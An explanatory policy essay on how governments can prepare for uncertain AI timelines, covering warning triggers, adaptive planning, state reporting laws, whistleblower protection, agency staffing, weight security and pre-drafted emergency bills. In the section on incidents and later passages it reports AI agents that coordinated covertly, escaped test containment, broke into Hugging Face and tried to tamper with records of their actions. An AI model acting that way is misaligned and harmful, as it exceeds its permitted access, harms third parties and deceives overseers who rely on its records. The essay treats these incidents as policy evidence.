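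Even a smaller acceleration would shorten warnings, and outsiders would have less warning than the developers. Companies use new systems internally first, so AI could take over much of the research before anyone outside notices. Anthropic reports that the share of its research work done by AI under only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. An agency receiving quarterly reports would have seen only one or two readings in between. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to require standard reports on AI's share of research and the pace of progress.

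Another proposal is for governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges. This is sensible if progress accelerates moderately. If progress became ten times faster, many prepared measures would still start too late, and only those already in operation would help much.

### Planning in stages

The worked example allows only one choice, at the start, but a government can revise its plans as it learns more. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for doing so and illustrates it with Dutch water management. Planners track information called *signposts*, and are meant to begin a prepared action when a signpost reaches a set value, called a *trigger*. A measure reaches its *adaptation tipping point* when it no longer meets its objective, and the expected date of that point is the measure's "sell-by date".

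The planners begin by defining success, such as having enough fresh water for the next hundred years. They list possible actions and estimate when each would stop being enough in different futures. These estimates can be rough, such as 40 to 60 years from now. They then draw a diagram like a metro map. Each line is an action, the line ends when the action would stop being enough, and the interchange stations show where the planners could switch to another action. After choosing a few routes, they decide which actions to take now, which to keep for later, and what to monitor.

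The Dutch example concerned the IJsselmeer, a large lake that stores fresh water. Existing arrangements looked adequate for about 30 years, and small improvements could add ten more. Raising the water level slightly with the existing infrastructure would be enough until the 2050s. A much larger rise would be enough beyond 2100, but it would need expensive works and would not be necessary before about 2080. Haasnoot and colleagues suggested regulating construction so that the larger rise stayed possible, and designing replacement sluices for different water levels. These steps cost little compared with raising the lake, but without them later governments might lose the option of the larger rise.

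A sell-by date also depends on what counts as success. Later modelling suggested that the same pathways would limit water shortages to about one a century. If the country would accept one shortage a decade, the existing plan might last about 50 years instead of 30. Politicians sometimes leave such targets vague, and then nobody can calculate a sell-by date. Haasnoot and colleagues relied on expert judgement and earlier modelling, and described the case as an illustration with many simplifications.

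An AI company's protection against criminals could be enough until a model becomes valuable enough for a hostile state to steal. If better protection takes two years to install and the company takes a month to decide, the trigger for upgrading has to come at least 25 months before that point. An attempted theft would come too late to protect that model, so the company would have to watch for an earlier sign, such as how quickly its models are gaining skills that a foreign army would want.

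Setting a trigger that far ahead is difficult even when the measurements are good. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, tried to do it for coastal flooding in New Zealand. They used three levels of flood:

| Stage | Five floods in ten years of a size that today has | Probability of coming before the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Early signal: start planning | an 18% chance in any year | 80% |
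| Trigger: decide to change course | a 5% chance in any year | 50% |
| Threshold: the present approach has failed | a 1% chance in any year | Not applicable |

So the trigger had only an even chance of coming before the threshold, and even then it might not leave enough lead time. Planners can choose a more sensitive trigger, but Stephens and colleagues found it difficult to avoid the risk of acting too soon. They had hourly sea-level records, and nobody has comparable records for dangerous AI capabilities, so planners have less reason to trust an AI trigger.

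Planners have nevertheless applied this approach to individual places. For the New Zealand settlements of Clive and East Clive, Traverse Environmental lists a sequence that starts with no change, then adds beach material and barriers to hold it in place, and ends with retreat from the shoreline. Such plans may still be needed if forecasting improves. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) says decision-makers may still face deep uncertainty even with better warnings of abrupt climate change, and suggests adaptive pathways as one way to handle that uncertainty.

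The method's main weakness for AI is that AI can change quickly. The Dutch planners had decades between most decisions, and sea level rises gradually enough to measure. An AI developer may release several models in a year, and one of them may have an ability its predecessor lacked. The method is still useful for working out which measures have to start early, but an AI plan needs reviewing much more often.

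### Why keeping a choice open can favour waiting or acting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why irreversible decisions need special care when better information is coming. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. A developer who leaves a valley alone this year can still build there next year, but nobody can restore the valley after flooding it for a dam. Comparing only the average benefits leaves out this difference and makes the dam look better than it is. The benefit of being able to choose later, with more knowledge, is called *option value*.

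Suppose, as an invented example, that a company can publish a model's weights now and gain 10, but with a 20% chance of causing irreversible harm of 40. The average result is 10 − 8, or 2. If the company waits a year, the gain falls to 8, but tests will show whether the model is dangerous. The company can then publish only if the model is safe, so the average result is 80% of 8, or 6.4. Someone who forgot about the tests would value publishing next year at 8 − 8, or zero, and would publish now.

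In this case, option value favours restraint because the company can publish later but can't withdraw the weights once others have copied them. The same reasoning can favour waiting when a government is deciding whether to build an expensive safeguard. The government can't recover the money if the capability never arrives, and another year of evidence might show that a different safeguard would work better.

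Option value therefore doesn't favour either side of an argument about AI regulation by default. An opponent of early rules may worry that they would permanently harm research, while a supporter may worry about permanently losing control of a dangerous model. The planner has to ask which mistake would be harder to undo, how bad each would be, and whether useful evidence will arrive while there is still time to choose.

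The timing condition limits the value of waiting, because a government that postpones a safeguard gains nothing from evidence that comes too late to use. In the worked example, the shelf version gives the government an option, but shorter warnings make that option less valuable because the government is less likely to be able to use it. Waiting is also worth little if nobody is doing the tests that would improve the decision.

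### Choosing a trigger

Possible triggers include the amount of computing used to train a model, test results, incidents and observed misuse. An *incident* here means an AI system doing something harmful or unauthorised that nobody intended, and *misuse* means a person deliberately using AI to cause harm. Earlier triggers leave more warning time but usually give weaker evidence of danger.

| Possible trigger | How early it comes | False alarms | Missed dangers |
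|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used | Before or during training | Large models with no dangerous skills | Efficient small models, or models improved after training |
| Test results | After training, and before release if testers have access | Models that do well on the test but badly in practice | Poor tests, or tests that fail to bring out an ability |
| Incidents | After a system has done something unauthorised | Careless containment mistaken for a new ability | Incidents that are rare, hidden or slow to appear |
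| Observed misuse | After somebody has caused or attempted harm | Attacks that would have worked without AI | Secret attacks, or attacks that nobody connects to AI |

If the trigger is the amount of computing used, a government could learn about a large training run before the model exists, because a developer has to arrange access to chips before training begins. However, Sarma and colleagues describe computing power as necessary but not sufficient for capability. A fixed limit would also become less useful over time, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computing, and further work on a finished model can improve it without an expensive new training run. This trigger is better for deciding which models to test first than for deciding whether to shut one down.

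**Test results.** Testing gives more direct evidence and can still be done before release, but scores can mislead. On a well-known exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts' score of roughly 90%. Many leading models then scored in the high 80s, so the exam could no longer separate them. Sarma and colleagues also cite research in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions in training.

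Those problems can make a model look more capable than it is. A test can also miss an ability because the testers wrote poor instructions or gave the model too few tools. Developers have a reason to prefer low scores if high ones would delay a product. Sarma and colleagues recommend independent testers, private questions and tests that change regularly. A high score doesn't prove that attackers would gain much from the model, because they may face practical obstacles that the test leaves out.

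**Incidents.** A real incident can reveal what a test missed. Chan and colleagues describe one in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal AI agents cyber tests to complete in isolation. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They also tried to tamper with records of what they had done. The incident gave strong evidence that the containment had failed, but only after the break-in.

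Officials often act after dramatic events because the public demands it. Stephens and colleagues explain that such events make poor early warnings in flood planning because their timing is partly random. Several early storms can cause premature action, and a quiet spell can cause a fatal delay. The researchers instead monitored smaller floods, which happen more often. AI agencies could similarly count near misses, such as agents reaching websites their instructions prohibit. Companies would have to report these consistently, because otherwise a rise in the count might only reflect more honest reporting.

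**Observed misuse** comes too late as a trigger to protect the first victims, though acting on it can still protect later ones. It can also be hard to interpret, because investigators need to know whether AI made the attack possible or only saved the attacker time. Its main advantage is that an attack might increase political support for safeguards, much as Haasnoot and colleagues note that a dry year can increase support for water measures. A government can use that support only if it has a workable measure ready.

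These triggers are most useful in combination. A large training run could prompt an agency to assign testers, and a worrying test result could prompt it to tighten security and finish preparing an emergency order, which it could hold until a second test. If the agency completed one month of the shelf version's two-month lead time after an earlier sign, the chance of being on time in the worked example would rise from 61% to 72%. It would also risk less money on false alarms than if it activated the whole measure at once.

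### Tying security to demonstrated ability

Sarma and colleagues argue that different areas of policy need different triggers. They want security measures to respond to demonstrated AI capabilities, but advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines for security, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would do far more harm than building test facilities too early. Help for workers can wait for visible job losses or falling wages, although governments need to build the benefit and training systems years beforehand. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts, because stopping and restarting it wastes money.

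The timing condition supports triggering security measures when testers demonstrate a dangerous capability, because waiting for widespread use could waste months of warning. But a model can have a capability for some time before anyone demonstrates it. A developer that tests only before public release may use a dangerous model internally for weeks without knowing what it can do. If security measures depend on demonstrated capability, developers therefore need to test during development and before internal use, as well as before release.

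AI developers already use this approach in *if-then commitments*, which are promises to take a named step if a named capability is found. Mengesha and colleagues like that these commitments specify who will act and how, without needing a forecast of the date. They also report that companies' published thresholds differ substantially, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Disagreement about a threshold can block action altogether, which they say has happened in climate negotiations.

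Sarma and colleagues are wary of "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. They say that people struggle to define a capability threshold in advance, argue about its importance when a model reaches it, and can't foresee every circumstance that should affect the response. These are good reasons not to close a data centre automatically because of one test score. Sarma and colleagues would instead use indicators to guide continuous assessment.

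Discussion uses up warning time, which weakens the case for leaving every step open to it. A confirmed test result could automatically start small, reversible steps, such as a second test or tighter access to the model, while officials decide on larger ones by a fixed deadline. The deadline should leave enough time for the measure to work, so a government that expects three months of warning and needs two months to carry out an order has at most one month to decide.

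## Starting with information, staff and security

The measures that people in AI policy most often recommend for every timeline are reporting by developers, protection for whistleblowers, technical hiring in government, legal definitions that an agency can update, and security standards for model weights. These measures build abilities that need to be in place before a test reveals a dangerous capability. If an agency has a month to decide how to respond and spends three weeks looking for someone who can interpret the test result, it will miss its deadline. The agency also has to learn of the result, and the company must still be the only one that has the model.

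### Radical optionality

The fullest case for starting with these measures comes from two legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and build up the ability to regulate well if it becomes clearly necessary. They make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility of "transformative AI" within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
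2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its benefits and risks will be, or how best to handle them.
3. A technology with such large civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

An earlier preview of the essay listed five assumptions. The extra one was that the benefits of transformative AI will probably outweigh its risks. Because the essay drops it, people who expect the risks to outweigh the benefits can also accept the argument.

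Besides the five measures above, Winter and Bullock recommend better information sharing within and between governments, and more testing of models by governments and independent organisations. They also oppose a broad federal ban on state AI laws before federal rules exist to replace them. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a gap in the rules could last for years.

The "radical" part is their call, in a text dated 20 April 2026, for "almost unlimited" public spending on these preparations. The published wording, which Clark quotes in *Import AI 456*, is "an extraordinary amount". They also want politicians to use their influence to support the preparations. They argue that even a 95% chance of wasting the money would be acceptable, because a 5% chance of helping would be valuable enough to justify it.

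The softer wording is easier to defend. With stakes that large, the calculation would justify almost any budget, much as minimax regret can. It also doesn't help a minister choose between two uses of the same staff.

### What developers have to report

Company reports help officials decide which models to test and whether to activate a measure they hold in reserve. Some laws require companies to publish information so that outside researchers can check it. Others require companies to report to an agency in confidence, which lets them include details that would help a thief or a rival if made public.

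California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do some of both. The deadlines below come from the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) and from Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, or of learning facts that make this a reasonable belief |
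| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | Tell a body such as the police within 24 hours, and still file the 72-hour report |
| Risks from models in internal use | Quarterly summary to the state | Quarterly summary to the state |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, it also requires independent audits of whether companies comply. The audits are due from 2028. Winter and Bullock see audits as the natural next step after reporting, and want auditors to judge whether a company's safety plan is adequate as well as whether the company follows it.

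The twelve-day difference between the Californian and New York reporting deadlines matters more if warnings are short. Suppose an incident is the first usable sign of a danger, so the wait for the report adds to the decision delay. If warnings averaged six months, as in the earlier worked example, twelve extra days would cut the shelf version's chance of starting in time from 61% to 57%. If warnings averaged 18 days, the same delay would cut any measure's chance roughly in half.

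A short reporting deadline doesn't help if the law doesn't cover the incident. California's SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one of the year's clearest warnings. But the state said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

Officials also have to use the information they receive. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, published by the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, points out that large developers must file their quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed. The filings could become a formality unless the state's Office of Emergency Services analyses them and shares what it learns.

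Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, their Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice. They value the law mainly as a source of evidence for later decisions, since early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones leave people exposed. But they too want California to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

Winter and Bullock would prefer the federal government to collect confidential reports, because most states lack the capacity to handle them securely. The federal government proposed a reporting rule under President Biden and abandoned it after President Trump revoked the order it was based on. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that New York could instead pass reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators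 already use.

### Whistleblowers

A company can report only what it has noticed, and it may prefer not to report some of that. Employees protected by a whistleblower law can tell the government what the company leaves out, giving officials a reason to investigate. The law might make companies pay somewhat more to defend lawsuits from disgruntled former staff. The government also needs people who can receive secret material safely, and it may take years to pass the law and persuade employees to trust it.

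The difficult cases are dangers that arise without anyone breaking the law. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning. California's general whistleblower protections cover employees who report violations of the law. SB 53 adds protection for disclosures about catastrophic risks, but only for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address those risks, so it doesn't cover an engineer on another team who comes across the same danger.

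The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, would fill this gap by protecting people who tell the government about "substantial and specific" dangers to public safety, even if no one has broken a law. American railway workers already have comparable protection. In the European Union, protection for people who report violations of the AI Act began in August 2026, but it generally doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

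New York has moved faster to give workers a way to report concerns. In September 2026, its attorney general's office publicised a portal where technology workers can report dangerous AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). A state can set up a portal much faster than it can pass a law, but employees who fear dismissal will want to know what the law protects before they use the portal.

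### People who can read the reports

Hiring good technical staff improves an agency's later decisions, including any decision to do nothing. Such staff can tell a company's exaggeration from a real danger and write narrower rules. Even plans that would leave most oversight to competing private regulators, such as those by Dean Ball and by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, need a government office competent to license and supervise those regulators.

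New York gives an idea of how long it takes to staff an oversight office. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. She announced the first full-time hire for the new office, known as DIGIT, on 21 September, almost six months later and just over three months before enforcement begins. The hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who ran compliance at an AI security company. His background suits enforcing a disclosure law, but DIGIT will also need people who can test a model. Some help with testing should come from a new research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital and will evaluate advanced systems independently.

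Bullock (2026) wrote in July that the UK's AI Security Institute receives ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), although the leading AI companies are mostly American. This ratio is good evidence that the US spends little by comparison. But he does not give either institute's budget or staff numbers, so the ratio does not show whether even the British institute could test several new models in the same month. Winter and Bullock think that Britain also spends far too little.

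Higher pay alone won't get governments the AI experts they need, because Meta has offered top researchers packages worth a billion dollars or more, and no government can match that. Successive British governments have made hiring from the leading AI laboratories a performance target for the institute. Winter and Bullock suggest that the US create a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency, and that the EU hire faster and insist less on balancing nationalities.

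A reserve corps would be cheap, but many of its members would work for the companies they had to judge, and those companies would want them most in the week the corps was called up. Competition for such people is strong. Since working on the Carnegie report, for example, one contributor has joined the Californian office that receives SB 53 reports, another has joined Anthropic and a third has joined OpenAI.

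### Definitions that don't go out of date

A legal definition determines which companies have to report, and an outdated one can leave out the most dangerous model. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, having apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but SB 1047's threshold could still have missed the model.

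SB 53 instead covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, as WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) explains. California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set the definition, because it can change a regulation much faster than a legislature can pass a bill. A government could then extend existing duties to a new kind of model without passing another law.

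This power costs taxpayers little, but companies near the threshold lose some certainty. An earlier version of SB 1047 had a definition that officials could update more easily, and Winter and Bullock think the fixed threshold based on cost was probably added to reassure startups. They accept that unelected officials shouldn't have unlimited discretion over such an important technology. As a compromise, the legislature could fix a minimum company size and let the agency adjust only the technical threshold. The RAISE Act already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

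### Securing the weights

If a company finds a dangerous ability before release, it can hold the model back while others repair their defences, unless someone steals the weights first. Winter and Bullock therefore want the US government to write detailed voluntary standards for physical security and cybersecurity across the AI supply chain. The government could later make meeting them a condition of federal grants and contracts, as the Department of Defense does with its cybersecurity certification for suppliers.

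Government officials know more than AI companies about some aspects of security. They have run a system of classified information and security clearances for decades, and they have intelligence about what foreign governments want to steal. Writing security standards would cost the government little, but companies would bear most of the cost of meeting them, and the strongest protection takes years to install.

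Two state laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, require large developers to publish descriptions of how they secure unreleased model weights. This lets outsiders notice a company that is doing very little, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

### Whether the burden is negligible

In their April text, Winter and Bullock say that their policies would impose "only negligible burdens on AI companies". LawAI's announcement of the essay uses the milder phrase "without imposing significant costs on innovation". The difference matters because the case for acting before the danger is certain depends on the burden being small.

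Their best example is the abandoned federal reporting rule, which by their account would have required about five companies to each send the government one email every few months. Companies suggested changes during the consultation, but none that the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea. Since then, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, as Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The leading developers also published safety frameworks before any state required them.

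But sending the email is the smallest part of the work. Somebody has to assess the model first, and lawyers have to check what the company says about it. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to write a memorandum recording their computing assumptions, their affiliates' revenue and their connections to New York, to establish which duties apply. Companies also have to track deadlines that differ by state. A business with $500 million in revenue can afford this, so its support for the law is weak evidence that a smaller developer can too. New York requires incident reports and basic transparency reports from every developer of a sufficiently large model, whatever the developer's revenue.

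The claim is therefore reasonable for reporting and whistleblower protection, although Winter and Bullock don't measure the hours or money involved. They concede that audits are more burdensome. The claim is least convincing for weight security, where protecting against a hostile state could slow research and cost a great deal. Voluntary standards avoid imposing that burden, but they let companies decline the protection. LawAI's milder wording fits the whole set of measures better. California could reduce the guesswork by asking developers how many staff hours they spent complying with SB 53 in its first year.

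### Too much government, or too little

Libertarians worry that an agency with new powers and staff will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock take this worry seriously, but reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that the powers to gather information and hire experts are not easily abused. Bullock adds that companies may be glad to have a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action, because the alternative is an incompetent one.

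Clark supports all their recommendations but doubts that reply. He writes that a determined government can use a power far more forcefully than its drafters intended. New York's experience partly supports the sceptics. On the day she announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, before the office had enforced anything, Hochul said the state could also look into an AI "kill switch". However, AI agents had broken out of their test environments several times that year, so she may have been responding to a real problem. Legislators could limit the risk by stating what an agency may do with the information it collects, and by requiring a separate vote for any power to stop a model.

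Supporters of precaution object that even an agency that understands a danger perfectly can't act on it without rules to enforce. Winter and Bullock answer that governments are bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also think that a bad regulatory regime can be hard to remove, and that strict rules in democracies might only leave the research to authoritarian states. They say anyone who still wants stricter rules should support capacity-building in the meantime, because it can pass now, unlike a treaty banning advanced AI development.

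That last argument is persuasive, but Winter and Bullock's plan may leave too little time to pass substantive rules. They start early on institutions because institutions take years, yet they expect to pass these rules after the need becomes clear, even though legislation takes years too. The 27 bills they cite as a reason not to block state laws are also a reason to doubt that Congress would act on short notice. They prefer conditional rules, which would take effect when a specified event occurs, and these would partly solve the problem if Congress passed them beforehand.

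An agency's leadership may also be the problem. A reader replying to Bullock's July article argued that it is very hard to build an expert staff when a president can replace an agency's leaders for political reasons. The reader pointed to *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court decision of 29 June 2026, and said it ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president can now remove at will.

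The essay comes closest to a reply when it discusses governments that abuse their power. Winter and Bullock deliberately left a major expansion of emergency powers out of their proposals, and they cite a dispute in which the US government seemed to them to be using such powers to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They argue that most of their measures help a government protect people without making it much better at threatening them. They also suggest allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

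This is a good reason to put testing and hiring before coercive powers. It doesn't solve the reader's problem, because the supervision that Winter and Bullock rely on includes the White House. A president who wanted a favourable safety report could dismiss the person who wrote an unfavourable one. State offices, independent testers and allied governments are harder for one president to control, which is a reason to pay for some duplication.

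### Checking that the capacity exists

A government can pass all these laws and still be unable to use them. DIGIT can't answer some of the questions below until reports start arriving in January 2027, but it can arrange for most of the answers before then.

| Question | Evidence that the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Will a technical expert read an incident report within a day? | A named person is on duty, weekends included, and the agency records how long each report waits |
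| Can that expert get a decision within days? | An official with authority has a named deputy and a written deadline |
| Does the law cover the incidents that matter? | Officials have compared the threshold with recent incidents; California's missed the Hugging Face break-in |
| Can the agency check a company's claim? | Its own staff or outside testers have repeated one of the company's tests |
| Can it share a confidential report the same day? | It has sent a sample report to another agency through a secure channel |
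| Can any employee report a lawful but serious danger? | The law protects all staff, and the person receiving the report can handle secrets |
| Can officials update the definition in time? | They know how many weeks a change takes and have drafted the next one |
| Would the weights survive a serious attempt at theft? | Outside specialists have tried to steal them, and the company has fixed the weaknesses they found |

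## Drafting legislation before it is needed

An agency that can interpret a worrying test result still needs the legal power to act on it. Lawyers can write most of a law before an emergency, so the legislature only has to fill in the missing details and vote.

### What a bill needs before it can pass in days

An emergency bill has seven parts. The table shows how drafters might divide the work for an AI bill.

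| Part | Settle early | Leave blank |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Which kinds of developer and model the law covers, and who may update the technical wording | Computing thresholds, and the names of today's models and companies |
| Trigger | Who must make a finding, on what evidence and by what deadline | The particular danger, if the powers would suit several |
| Powers | What officials may order, what they may not, and whether a court must agree | Which optional powers to switch on |
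| Responsible body | The agency, the office that decides and its deputy | The name of the person in that office |
| Money | The source of the funds, and a way to release them in instalments | The amount |
| Review | Who checks how officials use the powers, and how a company can appeal | The date of the first review |
| Expiry | The longest the law can last without a new vote | The end date |

A draft bill should leave blanks only for facts that a minister could fill in within an hour. Disputed questions should be settled early because they take longest to negotiate. If the drafters leave open whether a court must approve an order, legislators will argue about it during the emergency, when they have least time.

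In September 2025, US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill with most of these parts. It would make developers of the most advanced models join a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which could demand their code, training data and weights. A developer that refused, or that released a model without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and would then update the recommendation every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

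The bill provides no money and gives the department 90 days to set the programme up. So even if Congress passed it within a week of a warning, testing might not start for another three months, and the department would have to pay for testers from an existing budget.

Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" is also very broad. It includes any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which could describe a chatbot that answers in English after a user asks for French. The breadth does little harm in a programme that mainly collects data. But if an emergency bill used the same definition as its trigger, the emergency powers would be available almost all the time.

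### The flu bill that became the Coronavirus Act

In 2016, the British government tested its plans for pandemic influenza in Exercise Cygnus, which involved more than 950 people and ended with a three-day national rehearsal. Planning for the exercise had begun in 2014, but the response to Ebola delayed it, according to the UK government's *Exercise Cygnus Report*. The exercise produced 22 lessons, and the follow-up included a draft law. Officials later matched the lessons to the work of bodies such as the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, in an analysis released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

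The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) published a draft of the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* dated 21 January 2020. The draft opens by defining the "emergency period" and then provides for the emergency registration of nurses and other health workers. It has a placeholder for the responsible minister's name.

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 January | Date on the flu draft |
| 10 February | Ministers introduce the first coronavirus regulations, under a public health law of 1984 |
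| 19 March | The government introduces the Coronavirus Bill |
| 23 March | The House of Commons holds its first debate on the bill |
| 25 March | The bill becomes law |

The February and March dates come from the House of Commons Library (2020) and the Health Foundation's *Coronavirus Act 2020*. The flu draft took 64 days to become a coronavirus law, but the bill was in Parliament for only the last six. The government had aimed for 31 March, ahead of the expected peak in infections, according to an official paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

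According to the same paper, officials adapted the draft by asking each department to confirm that the measures it had rejected for influenza were still unnecessary, and to say what else Covid-19 might require. They also wanted agreement among the four UK nations, so that people would feel the law treated them equally. Another official document, from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), explains that although Covid-19 was "medically distinct" from influenza, the legal needs of the two outbreaks were "not fundamentally distinct".

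This was right for much of the bill. A retired nurse can rejoin the register in the same way whichever virus is spreading, and the clause on emergency registration carried over into the Act. In October 2020, a minister told Parliament that the flu draft had given the government proposals it could "rapidly" tailor. In the same statement, the minister conceded that Exercise Cygnus was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic, or to work out how to prevent widespread transmission (Parallel Parliament, 2020).

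The strategy failed because the planners had prepared mainly to cope with a disease that was already spreading, and by March the government also needed to stop people meeting. It ordered people in England to stay at home under the 1984 law, which was already in force and gave ministers broad powers over infectious disease. The legal text was much more adaptable than the strategy behind it, and this older, more general law filled part of the gap.

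An AI bill written with criminal hackers in mind could have the same problem. If an AI system escaped its developer's control, the bill's clauses on reporting, staff and money would work just as well, but a trigger that required evidence of a criminal attack would not work as well, because there might be no criminal. Drafters could check for this by testing the bill against a danger it wasn't written for.

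Speed also reduced scrutiny. The UK government's *Coronavirus bill* (2020), a summary of the bill's effects, states that no formal impact assessment was necessary because the law was temporary emergency legislation. Parliament regained some scrutiny later because most of the Act expired after two years and the Commons could vote every six months on whether to keep it. But officials who had a draft for years could have assessed much of its impact in advance.

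### The bank plan behind the glass

The US Treasury prepared a policy for the 2008 financial crisis but did not have a finished bill. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson had tried to organise a rescue using the banks' own money, but the banks disagreed about prices and it never started. He learned from this the limits of persuasion without legal powers or public money, according to a Brookings discussion draft (2018). In February 2008, he asked his staff to work on options with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Two of his advisers, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo called "Break the Glass", after the glass over a fire alarm. Paulson and the two advisers took it to the Federal Reserve's chairman, Ben Bernanke, in April, according to Bank Director's *Break the Glass*.

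The memo had four options:

- buy up to $500 billion of mortgage-related securities that banks could no longer sell;
- insure those securities against further losses;
- put public money directly into banks in return for shares;
- refinance large numbers of home loans through a federal housing agency.

The main proposal was to buy mortgage-backed securities, and after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to do so (Swagel, 2009). The request was three pages long and would have stopped courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Congress had to work out the oversight while markets were falling, and the House of Representatives rejected the first version. The law that passed on 3 October released the money in instalments, limited some executives' pay, and created a special inspector general and a congressional oversight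 panel.

The Treasury then used the money differently, announcing on 14 October that it would put $250 billion of capital into banks. Davis Polk's *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008) attributed this to the "extraordinary discretion" that Congress had just granted. The programme eventually put capital into nearly 700 lenders, according to a second discussion draft from Brookings (2018). Buying bank shares was legal because the Act defined a "troubled asset" to include any financial instrument whose purchase the Treasury secretary, after consulting Bernanke, considered necessary for financial stability. In December, the Treasury used the same fund to rescue car companies.

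The preparation was useful because the Treasury had already considered buying bank shares when it had to change course. The broad definition was useful too, because Paulson would have had to return to Congress in the middle of a panic if the law had covered only mortgage securities. But legislators who had voted to buy bad mortgages found that the money had gone to bank shares instead. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009) was still asking "What is Treasury's strategy?" six months after the law passed.

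People drafting AI legislation face the same choice between a law that is too narrow to help and one that allows almost anything. The instalments are worth copying. A legislature could give an agency broad powers for sixty days and a first payment, then require it to explain its plan before extending those powers or releasing more money.

### Why a computing threshold gets out of date

The definition of a dangerous model is the part of an AI bill most likely to become outdated before the bill is needed. Two bills in Congress define such models by the amount of computing used to train them, which is easier to measure than their abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the second, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. The table's details about their bill come from the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could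 ban powerful AI in the US*.

| | Hawley-Blumenthal, 2025 | Sanders-Casar, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | At least 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Changing the threshold | The energy secretary proposes a new definition, and Congress has to enact a joint resolution approving it | The secretary of a new Department of AI adjusts it every year |
| Effect on covered models | Developers must take part in government testing | A pause on training and release until the department is ready, then federal approval |
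| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations |
| Expiry | Seven years | None for the ban on superintelligence |

The Sanders-Casar threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover more models. It is also much easier to change. Updating the Hawley-Blumenthal definition would require a joint resolution, which needs both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature, so it would be about as hard as passing another law.

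Updates matter because better training methods can leave high-risk systems below a fixed line, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that took *C* operations to train, and better methods divide the computing needed by *g* each year. A model with that ability can slip under a fixed threshold *T* after

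*t* = ln(*C*/*T*) / ln *g* years

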